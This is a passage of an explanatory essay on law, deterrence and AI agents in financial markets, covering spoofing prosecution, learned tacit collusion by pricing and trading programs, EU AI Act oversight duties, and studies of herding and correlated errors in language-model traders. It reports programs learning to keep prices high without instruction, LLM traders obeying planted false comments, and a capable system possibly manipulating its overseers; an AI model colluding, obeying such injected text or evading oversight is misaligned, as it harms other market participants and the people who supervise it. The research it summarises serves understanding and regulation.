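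A program can split a large gain into many tiny offences. Suppose it makes a million illegal trades that gain 50 cents each, or $500,000 in all, and investigators notice one trade in 100,000, or about ten. If they fine the owner $1,000 for each trade they notice, the fines total about $10,000 and the scheme is still profitable. But high volume helps the investigators if one discovery leads them to the rest. They are almost certain to notice at least one of the million trades, so a single fine of slightly more than $500,000 for the whole scheme would deter it. Deterrence therefore depends on whether investigators can link the trades to one another and to an owner.

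Delay also weakens deterrence. Suppose an offender who gains $1 million has to pay $3 million if caught. A one-in-three chance of being caught is then enough to deter. But if the payment comes six years later, and the offender can earn 10% a year in the meantime, the $3 million is worth only $1.7 million at the time of the offence, so the chance of being caught has to exceed 59%.

A fine can't take more than the offender has. If a company holds $10,000 and its AI agent earns $1 million illegally, sending the proceeds abroad every evening, the company can lose at most $10,000. That won't deter it even if it is certain to get caught. Prison can deter people when fines can't, but a program can't be imprisoned. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers penalties for the agents themselves, such as disabling them or confiscating their assets. Developers may not want to build agents that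 can be penalized this way, and it is unclear whether the threat would change what an agent does.

### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in London. He used spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge how much is for sale. According to the complaint that the CFTC (2015) filed against him, in about June 2009 he modified an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once. As the price moved, the program shifted these orders to keep them at least three or four price steps above the lowest selling price. If the lowest price was 1,100, for example, the nearest order would be at 1,100.75 or higher, where other traders could see it but were unlikely to fill it. The CFTC alleged that Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days between April 2010 and April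 2015, including the day of the flash crash.

| Date | Event | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | The program runs for over two hours before the crash | – |
| 21 April 2015 | British police arrest Sarao at the request of the United States | Almost 5 years |
| 9 November 2016 | Sarao pleads guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud | 6 years 6 months |
| 28 January 2020 | A judge in Chicago sentences him | Almost 9 years 9 months |

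The court ordered Sarao to give up about $12.9 million and pay a penalty of exactly twice that, according to Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation*. If payment came without delay, a trader who expected to pay three times the gain would hold back only if the chance of paying exceeded one in three. Few spoofers can have thought the chance was that high, since Sarao was only the second person to face criminal prosecution for spoofing. Collecting the money was also a problem, since fraudsters had taken most of the £45 million he made from trading, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader*.

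The charges against Sarao originally carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. He served four months in a London jail after his arrest, and the judge added a year of home detention. A probation officer warned that US authorities might not be able to enforce the home detention in Britain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

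Prosecutors had asked for no more prison time, partly because of Sarao's extensive help. He showed investigators how to recognise spoofing in the order book, and the government reprogrammed its detection software. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reported that more than a dozen other people later faced spoofing charges. Prosecutors accepted a smaller penalty for one offender in return for a better chance of catching others. This deliberately repaired deterrence as a safeguard, but years after the spoofing began.

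Sarao's orders probably had little to do with the crash. The CFTC alleged that they put almost $200 million of downward pressure on the price and contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, tested this claim using order data accurate to the millisecond. They found an unusual excess of sell orders far from the best price, consistent with Sarao's method, but such orders had little or no relationship with later price movements. They concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the mutual fund company's large sell program, in an already nervous market, was enough to explain it. They could not rule out that some trading programs reacted to the distant orders and withdrew.

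In a proposed settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), Sarao accepted the allegations and admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. But defendants have many reasons to settle, and an admission is weak evidence of what moved a market.

Aldrich and colleagues also argued that, even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. The threat of punishment can't discourage people from causing a harm they don't expect. But the ban on spoofing can deter the tactic whether or not it ever causes a crash, because prosecutors need to prove only that the trader meant to cancel the orders.

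### Intent and agreement

Market makers also cancel orders constantly as prices change, so the same cancellation can be lawful or criminal depending on the reason for it. Sarao's reason was fairly easy to infer because his program kept moving its orders away from buyers. Suppose a firm trains a program only to make a profit. Through trial and error, the program learns to place large orders and cancel them before they are filled, because this earns more, although nobody at the firm planned or coded this strategy.

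Most criminal offences require what lawyers call a guilty mind. Kolt describes two proposals for dealing with programs that have none. Lawmakers could define intent in a way that fits algorithms, or they could expect AI agents to avoid anything that would be illegal if a person did it. The Californian and New York laws on advanced AI models already use wording like the second proposal's for certain risks. They refer to conduct that would be a crime, such as assault or extortion, if a human committed it.

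Cartel law has a similar gap. Sellers usually break the law if they agree to keep prices high, but usually not if each keeps prices high because it has noticed that price cuts provoke price wars. Economists call the second practice tacit collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, noted that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements. That approach leaves little collusion unpunished if sellers struggle to coordinate without talking, but it would leave more unpunished if pricing programs make such coordination easier.

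### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is what the sellers charged in recent rounds. The score estimates the profit that will follow, now and later. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

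new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much it values later profit. Suppose the old score is 100, the profit is 20, the best score in the new situation is 110, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. The new score is then 102.45. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens.

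In the basic version, two identical sellers set prices at the same time in each round. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, each lasting until the programs' behaviour settled, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds. The programs could not communicate, were not instructed to collude and started with no information about the market. They ended up charging somewhat less than a monopolist would, but far more than competing sellers should. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers, but still substantial.

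High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn, so Calvano and colleagues examined how they responded to a price cut. When one program undercut the other, a temporary price war followed, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Suppose each seller earns 10 a round at the high price. A seller that undercuts earns 15 for one round, then 5 in each of three rounds of price war. Over the four rounds it makes 30 instead of 40, so a program that has learned that undercutting leads to a price war keeps its price high.

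*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar experiment on trading. The programs also used Q-learning, and played speculators who know something about an asset's value that the rest of the market doesn't. If one speculator buys heavily, the price rises and the opportunity shrinks for all of them. They make more money as a group if each trades gently, but market prices then reflect less of what they know. The programs learned to trade gently "without agreement, communication, or intent", and earned more than competing speculators should.

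Dou and colleagues found that this happened in two ways. When there was little random trading, the programs could detect from the price that a rival had traded too heavily, and the threat of retaliation deterred them from doing so. When there was a lot of random trading, a flaw in how they learned made them cautious. Suppose heavy trading earns either 62 or −38 with equal chance, so 12 on average, while gentle trading always earns 10. A program that has a learning rate α of 0.1, looks only at the current round, and correctly scores heavy trading at 12 will lower that score to 7 after one bad round. Gentle trading now scores higher, so the program rarely tries heavy trading again and may never correct the mistake. A lucky round has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps trading heavily until losses bring the score back down.

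In Wharton's summary of the research, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, the researchers call this second route collusion through "artificial stupidity" and say it surprised them. It is also harder for the law to deal with because no program is punishing another, so an investigator has no pattern of retaliation to find, as there might be with the first route.

Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair objection to the word and describes the legal gap well, but traders on the other side lose the same money whatever the behaviour is called.

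A more serious objection is that real firms would not behave like the ones in these experiments. *Artificial Collusion*, a study in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning takes far too long to reach collusion to be useful to a firm. Collusion also requires the sellers to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though another pricing rule would earn them more. The study suggests that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate so closely, which the law already covers. It finds no reason yet for competition authorities to be overly suspicious of pricing programs, except those that carry out a cartel agreement or were designed to collude.

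The learning time matters less in faster markets. A shop that changes its prices once a day would need almost 1,400 years to complete 500,000 rounds, but at one round a second, the same learning takes less than six days. The need for identical programs is a stronger objection, although Kolt expects many AI agents to run on a few underlying models, which would make similar behaviour more likely. Neither experiment shows that programs have raised prices this way in a real market.

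The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists collusion between AI systems among the sources of risk that developers should consider, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). But the code is voluntary and doesn't change what a competition authority has to prove in a cartel case. If two firms' programs learn on their own to keep prices high, there may still be no agreement to punish.

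### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to prepare for harm before it happens, and those that fail to can be fined. Article 14 requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override it, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

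Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties suit AI agents badly. The duties depend on a person being able to follow what the system is doing in real time and to stop or undo it, which may be impossible if many agents are interacting faster than anyone can read. A kill switch that responds to a particular event works only if someone has predicted that event. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to, and some actions are irreversible. Article 14 also sets no response time, whereas the EU's rules on trading algorithms require alerts within five seconds.

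The provider, the company that builds the system, must explain how to oversee it. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty for the user to carry out all of the provider's oversight measures.

The oversight duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most were due to apply. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain the oversight rules for both providers and users.

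| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Transparency duties under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Once the duties apply, their deterrent effect will depend on whether anyone detects violations. The Act does not let people sue over a breach, although they can sue under other EU laws, so detection falls almost entirely to public authorities. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and most of its units do other work. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that it pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while leading AI companies commonly pay $241,000 to $422,000 in their European offices.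 In the deterrence condition, a shortage of experts lowers p, and large fines can only partly make up for it.

### When the authorities catch everyone

AI agents could also make enforcement too effective. Kolt points out that authorities today detect and punish only some offences, because people and organisations have limited capacity. Agents that watch everything could create "perfect enforcement", in which even the smallest offence leads to a penalty.

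The same fine becomes much harsher when every violation is caught. Suppose a driver overstays a parking meter 100 times a year, wardens catch one case in 50, and the fine is $60. The driver pays about $120 a year. If cameras and software catch every case, the same habit costs $6,000, although the law hasn't changed. A fine of $1.20 would keep the expected penalty the same.

Under the deterrence condition, fines must be high where offenders rarely get caught, so some penalties probably make sense only when enforcement is patchy. This is hard to prove for any particular law, because statutes rarely record how many offenders their drafters expected to escape. It also doesn't apply to every offence. Few people would think the penalty for murder too harsh if the police caught every murderer. Also, drivers who knew they would get caught would mostly stop overstaying in parking spaces, so the extra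 burden would fall mainly on those who forget or can't get back in time.

Speed also lets penalties pile up before the offender hears of the first one. A driver with an expired registration who passes 20 cameras a day could collect 200 fines in the ten days before a letter arrives. At $60 each, that comes to $12,000. A police officer would probably have written one ticket, and the driver would have renewed the registration.

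Lawmakers could fix both examples by lowering the fine or requiring a warning first. Kolt's main worries are harder to fix. Perfect enforcement could suppress civil disobedience against unjust laws, and people who want to challenge a law in court might be punished before they can make their case. Perfect enforcement would also give great power to whoever controls the agents, which could be a company or an authoritarian government.

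### Agents with several owners

A common reply to these concerns is that the law already holds people and firms responsible for what their machines do. The SEC penalised Knight Capital for its faulty router although nobody at the firm had meant to send four million trades. Kolt acknowledges that the law has for centuries dealt with corporations and governments, which also have superhuman abilities and no mind of their own, but calls the law's record with them mixed.

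The reply is most convincing when one agent with one owner causes the harm. A harder test is a hypothetical case in which a clinic, a wholesaler and a courier each use an agent to manage deliveries. The courier's agent postpones a vaccine delivery to fill a van. The clinic will be closed at the new delivery time, so its agent redirects the vaccines to a depot. The wholesaler's agent approves the change because a tracking tool, made by a fourth company, wrongly lists the depot as refrigerated. The agents make these decisions in under a second, and the vaccines, worth $30,000, spoil overnight.

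Existing law gives the clinic a reasonable chance of compensation. If the wholesaler promised to deliver usable vaccines, the clinic can claim under the contract without proving which agent made the mistake, though the wholesaler will answer that the clinic's own agent chose the depot. A patient who falls ill after missing a vaccination is in a weaker position, because the patient has no contract with the wholesaler or the courier and would probably have to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the illness. This may be hard to prove, since each agent made a sensible choice given what it knew and the records are split among four companies.

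Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. They consider it worst for the makers of the tools that agents use, because the AI Act treats them as neither model providers nor system providers. In this case, the toolmaker is the company whose tracking tool was wrong.

Shared responsibility also weakens deterrence. Suppose the three owners expect a $30,000 loss like this once a year, and any one of them could prevent it with a check that costs $15,000 a year. If each expects to bear a third of the loss, $10,000, none of them will pay for the check. If the contract makes the wholesaler bear the full loss, the wholesaler will pay for it. Making every owner liable for the whole loss could also work, but all three might then buy the same check, spending $45,000 a year to prevent a $30,000 loss.

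Existing law therefore works best when it settles in advance who must prevent the harm. In US share trading, for example, the Market Access Rule makes the broker responsible for checking each order. The patient in the vaccine case has no equivalent of that broker, and neither do customers who pay more because several sellers' programs have each learned not to cut prices.

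## How groups of AI agents behave in markets

Pricing programs that learn not to undercut one another act alike because it is profitable. AI agents could also act alike when none of them profits from it, for instance by all selling the same share in the same minute. That would defeat safeguards that rely on people acting differently from one another. For example, market makers need buyers to arrive soon after sellers, and banks need customers to want their money on different days.

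Suppose 1,000 agents each manage shares in the same company, and each has a 5% chance per day of mistakenly selling 100 of them. If the mistakes are independent, the agents sell about 5,000 shares a day and almost never more than 8,000, which a market maker that can absorb 10,000 shares a day handles easily. Now suppose all the agents make the mistake on the same days. They sell 100,000 shares on about one day in 20 and none on the others. Each agent is as reliable as before, so testing agents individually would not reveal the difference.

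### Herding and common cause

An agent that sells because it has seen others selling is herding. Agents can also act alike because of a common cause, when each reacts separately to something they share, such as a model, data or a prompt (the written instructions a person or company gives a model). If 1,000 agents read the same false news report and sell without seeing one another's trades, the report is a common cause.

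Hiding recent trades from the agents would prevent herding but would do nothing about the false report. Researchers can tell the two apart, at least in a laboratory, by running the agents separately so that none can see what the others do. If the agents still act alike, their behavior has a common cause.

Officials often use "herding" both for agents copying one another and for agents reacting in unison without copying. The Bank of England told members of parliament in April 2026 that its tests of AI would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*.

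### A test of herding

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested language models for herding by repeating an experiment first run on people. In the original (Cipriani and Guarino, 2009), 32 professionals from financial institutions in London traded an imaginary asset in groups of eight. The asset was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader's only private information was a signal, good or bad, that was right 70% of the time.

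In each round, everyone stated whether they would buy, sell or stay out on a good signal and on a bad one. A computer then picked one person, showed that person their signal and carried out the trade. The others saw the trade but not the signal, and the computer adjusted the price. After eight rounds everyone had traded once.

The professionals played two versions of this market. In the fast-price version, the price fully reflects every trade. It starts at 50, and one purchase raises it to 70. The next trader should value the asset at 50 after a bad signal and sell, or at 84 after a good signal and buy. Traders always do best by following their own signals, because the price already includes whatever the earlier trades reveal.

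In the slow-price version, the computer sets prices as if there were probably no news about the asset and most trades were random, so two purchases raise the price to only about 58. A trader who knows there is news should value the asset at about 69 even after a bad signal. That trader should therefore buy whatever the signal, which means herding can be profitable in this version.

Hansen and Lee replaced the 32 professionals with 32 simulated participants and gave them similar instructions. In each round, they reminded the participants of past trades and of their own earlier reasoning. They ran the experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all from 2024 or early 2025. The table gives the average across the four models. The human herding figures come from Hansen and Lee (2026), a later presentation of *Financial Stability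 Implications of Generative AI*.

| Decision | People, fast price | AI, fast price | People, slow price | AI, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, stay out on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| *Part of the row above that was herding* | *4.9%* | *0%* | *6.2%* | *0%* |
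| Stay out whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The simulated participants never herded, but the professionals herded in only 5 or 6% of their decisions, so there was little herding to remove. The larger difference is that the professionals much more often stayed out of the market or otherwise disregarded their signals.

The models avoided herding mainly by ignoring other traders' choices. In 63% of their explanations, they based the asset's value on their private signal alone. In one slow-price session, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one, so it chose to sell if its signal was bad. But given the earlier trades, the asset's expected value was 83 even with a bad signal, so selling at 62 meant an expected loss of 21.

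The same habit sometimes led the models to trade against the majority. In a fast-price session, a run of sales lowered the price to about 16, which strongly suggested the asset was worthless. Two simulated participants chose to buy even on a bad signal because they still valued it at 30.

The simulated participants avoided herding, but their decisions were still less varied than people's. A rough measure of this is the chance that two randomly chosen decisions fall into the same category in the table, leaving out the herding row. In the fast-price version, the chance is 30% for people and 47% for the models. In the slow-price version, it is 34% for people and 95% for the models, three of which followed their signals every time.

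The models' trades differed mostly because the experiment gave them different signals. Agents that read the same news feed would receive much the same signal and, if they relied on it, would trade alike. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI could make reactions to news more diverse, but that holds only if the agents have different information. They leave the effects of many firms using the same model to other researchers.

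### Prompts that brought herding back

Firms will want the agents they deploy to make money, so Hansen and Lee also tested the effect of advice. Whenever herding was theoretically the most profitable choice, they told the simulated participants so in the prompt. In the slow-price version, herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded three quarters of the time, while Nova Pro never did. Average expected profit per decision roughly quadrupled, from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

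No firm could give exactly this advice, because in a real market nobody knows for certain when herding is the best choice. The result shows that most of these models will herd when told to, but it doesn't show that they would discover herding for themselves. Still, the profits give firms a reason to train or instruct agents to pay more attention to other people's trades.

Other changes to the prompt had little effect. Herding stayed at or close to zero when Hansen and Lee made the currency worthless, made each unit worth a million pounds, or told the models to act like people driven partly by greed and fear.

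The colours of the signals mattered much more. In the main experiment, white meant good and blue meant bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, against the usual convention, a quarter of all decisions contradicted the signal. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong. Llama 3 began to herd, and the newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as before.

Hansen and Lee suspect that people might confuse the colours too, but eight people would be unlikely to all do so in every round. Eight copies of Claude 3.5 did, without imitating one another. This is a clear example of errors with a common cause, and an institution that relied on participants to correct one another would have had no one to do it.

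Results from similar experiments may also depend on details of the set-up. A 2025 study by Muntoni, which Hansen and Lee discuss in their later draft, also found that AI traders produced prices that were steadier and closer to the asset's value than those people produced. Unlike Hansen and Lee's finding, Muntoni's changed with the wording of the prompt and with the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

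### More capable models, more similar errors

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different language models make different mistakes by giving seven of them the same 64 market situations. The situations varied in the recent trend, the volatility, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its true value.

The researchers worked out how each model's trades usually responded to the gap between price and value, then looked at the part of each trade that the gap didn't explain. Suppose a share is worth $120 and costs $100. If a model usually buys 10 shares at that gap but buys 13 this time, perhaps because the price has been rising, the unexplained part is 3 shares. If other models also buy more than usual in the same situations, the unexplained parts of their trades are correlated.

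When leftovers are correlated, averaging cancels only part of them, as with the 100 traders who misjudged the value of a share. Ross and colleagues measured a variance (the typical size of a leftover, squared) of 0.021 for a single model. They estimated that averaging any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010, which implies an average correlation between models of about 0.48.

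| Number of models | Variance if they were independent | Variance at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.010 |

Averaging across an unlimited number of these models would reduce error only about as much as averaging across two independent ones. A market with 10,000 such agents would have little of the variety that averaging needs, even though it might look crowded and competitive.

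The leftovers were more strongly correlated between models that scored higher on general capability tests unrelated to trading. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. A bank that buys models from three companies to avoid depending on one may therefore get less variety than it expects.

This evidence is suggestive, but seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could sway the result. Ross and colleagues also averaged each model's five answers to each situation, which removes some of the randomness that would make single agents differ in practice. Some of the leftovers may also be sensible responses to trends or analysts' views, which good traders would share.

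Studies outside finance also suggest that language models tend to make the same mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and others, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. They also cite Goel and others, who found that this agreement increases as models become more capable.

### True and false information

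AI agents that act alike can make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random. The rest were copies of a single model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and received an estimate of the true value. The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders rose. When all the traders were AI, the average error was only 1.3 to 2.1 points, because they all corrected the same mispricing.

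The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments in each round, all saying that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. If the asset is worth 120 and costs 100, a trader that accepts the comments values it at 84 to 90 and sells when it should buy. With these comments, the price moved further from the true value as the share of AI traders rose. With only AI traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

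When the comments were vague and mixed, every order from the AI traders pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

The test was harsh in several ways. The comments told the traders to act on the lower estimate, so the test measured obedience as well as gullibility. Every AI trader saw the same comments and no rebuttal. The market also had no well-informed traders to buy the underpriced asset, as some investors in a real market probably would.

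The simulation also doesn't directly show that better models make markets riskier. Each simulated market contained copies of only one model, and those copies would have behaved similarly whether or not different capable models resemble one another. The claim in the paper's title depends on combining this result with the correlations from the 64 situations. A more direct test would compare a market containing several different weak models with one containing several different strong models.

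### When identical copies disagree

Copies of one model don't always act alike, even with the same prompt. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, studied a game that resembles a bank run. An investment fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 must choose whether to take their money out now or wait. Leaving pays 1 for certain. To pay each person who leaves, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and those who stay bear the loss. If W others leave, staying pays

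2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing.

When θ is 0.6, the payoff from staying is 1.2 if nobody else leaves, exactly 1 if 20 others leave, and 0.79 if 29 do. If θ is below 0.5, leaving is better whatever the others do, and if it is above about 0.77, staying is better. In between, the best choice depends on what the others choose.

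Anand and colleagues first let programs play the game using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments. After 500,000 rounds, the programs had settled on almost the same rule. They all left when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above.

The researchers then made the fund risky by having its investments pay the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, rather than a return proportional to θ. The average return was unchanged, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. But the programs now tended to leave even when θ was high enough that staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

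The cause was a flaw much like the one Dou and colleagues found in trading programs, which rarely retried a choice after bad luck. Suppose θ is 0.8, nobody else leaves, and a program's estimate of the average value of staying is correct, at 1.6. Each default lowers that estimate by 10%, so five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, less than the 1 that leaving always pays. The flaw raised the programs' profits in the trading experiment, but in the fund it led them to leave a good investment together.

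Anand and colleagues also ran the game with 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. The risk of default made almost no difference to their choices, because the copies calculated the average payoff. They chose correctly when θ was very low or very high, but in the middle range some left and some stayed, even though all received the same prompt and the researchers set the model's randomness to zero.

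The written reasoning shows where the copies diverged. Some assumed the others would stay because that was best for everyone, some assumed the others would play safe, and some treated both choices as equally likely. Some made no assumption and picked the option with the better worst case. The game gives no reason to prefer one of these approaches, and tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to switch a copy from one to another.

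This disagreement cost the investors money. If θ is 0.55 and 15 investors leave, those who stay receive 0.98, slightly less than the 1 they could have had by leaving. If everyone stays, each receives 1.1. Losing half its active investors is better for the fund than losing all of them, but harder to plan for, because the fund can't tell in advance how many will leave.

The copies became more consistent when each received a slightly different estimate of θ instead of the exact figure. They all then reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some cut-off. Their actions differed because their estimates did, and their choices closely matched economic theory.

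This experiment used only one language model, and the prompt gave it the exact formula for the payoffs, which no real investor has. Still, the result limits what one can infer from the fact that agents share a model. Identical copies seem most likely to act alike when the problem appears to have one right answer, as it did when Ross and colleagues supplied false commentary. They may choose differently when several answers are defensible.

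### Project Logos

*Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The BIS, which serves central banks, is building the simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank.

The project will compare how language models and rule-based programs, acting as investment managers, divide money among investments under the same conditions. The central banks want to know how the models interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. The project would follow the same managers over time, whereas each copy of DeepSeek's model made only one choice in the fund game. But it will compare the models with rule-based programs, so it may not settle whether AI managers are more alike than human ones.

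BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had reported no results. It was still under way in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### How much AI agents trade today

Official concern has grown over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

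Hall warned about what agents could do, but in its stability report later that month, the committee judged that the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, Business Quarter reports. The committee also noted that agents could move deposits and investments faster even if every one worked as intended.

A survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026 gives some figures for financial firms.

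| How firms use AI agents | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within set restrictions | 46% |
| To act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| To act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures are shares of firms, not of trading. The survey counts a firm whether its agent answers customers' emails or buys bonds, and one large firm could affect a market more than a hundred small ones. The survey is consistent with the committee's view that autonomous agents play a small part so far, but it doesn't measure the size of that part.

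Firms can also act alike without giving agents any autonomy. If many fund managers ask similar models what to do about the same news and usually accept the answer, their trades will be correlated even though a person approves each one. A 2025 study by Cheng and others, cited in Hansen and Lee's later draft, used ChatGPT outages to show that investors' use of it affects trading decisions and market outcomes. Europe's markets regulator has noted that some trading firms also use AI models to produce signals that ordinary algorithms turn into orders. A count of autonomous agents would include neither these firms nor the investors who act on a model's advice.

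People do not always vary much in how they trade either. The Bank of England observed in its November report that hedge funds in many government bond markets pursue similar strategies with large amounts of borrowed money. When these funds have to reduce their debts, they may all sell at once. Information from market participants suggests that this contributed to a recent rise in French government bond yields, though the report found only limited effects on other markets.

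## Proposals for safeguards that work at machine speed

Human approval does not stop traders from acting alike, and agents can act too fast for anyone to approve each step. In a speech on 30 June 2026, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, but they take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that when a person has to approve everything, usually either that person becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a highly capable system might also overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it.

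An institution that can't check each step can automate the safeguard, slow the agents down or keep them out.

| Strategy | What triggers it | What it does | Who can reverse it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate the safeguard | A measurement crosses a set limit | Software blocks an action or stops an agent | The operator or a regulator, often after a mistaken stop has done harm | It measures the wrong thing, or has the same fault as the agent |
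| Slow the agents | Each action, or actions above a set rate | Adds a fee, a delay or a cap | The operator, by changing the fee, delay or cap | Owners run more agents, or move to a service without limits |
| Keep agents out | An agent requests access, or a service detects one | Refuses access | The service's owner or a regulator | The agent passes for a person or breaks in |

Stock exchanges already use the first two in their trading halts, order checks and deliberate delays. Most newer proposals would extend these safeguards to markets and services that have no equivalent.

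### The Bank of England's questions

Breeden asked whether markets need a guardrail that would limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Existing halts respond to prices, whatever the cause. Before using a halt meant only for faulty AI, regulators would have to establish that AI was at fault, and the full diagnosis of the 2010 flash crash took almost five months. A regulator might prefer to stop only the agents that run on the faulty model, but it would then have to know which model produced each firm's orders.

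Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public goals. Suppose a fund's agent can save the fund $1 million by selling everything at once, which would push the price down by 2% and cost other investors $5 million. If the agent's objective is only the fund's profit, it sells at once. If the objective also subtracts $600,000 for each percentage point the agent moves the price, the $1.2 million penalty for selling at once exceeds the $1 million saving, so the agent sells slowly.

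The fund gives up $1 million by using the second agent, so it has a reason to choose the first unless every fund must follow the same rule. Tomašev and colleagues make the more general point that safer agents may lose business to less careful ones, because safety checks take computing power and time. They suggest certifying safe agents so that customers will pay more for them, but acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Breeden also warned that an agent's objectives could drift from those its owner set.

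The third set of questions concerned backups. Breeden raised the possibility of letting one bank take over another's basic functions, and of requiring key firms either to keep completely separate standby systems or to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly on empty machines. Backups help even when nobody detects the fault in time, because customers can keep making payments while engineers work. But the standby system has to be completely separate, because a copy of the same software may fail at the same moment.

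### Brakes for an economy of agents

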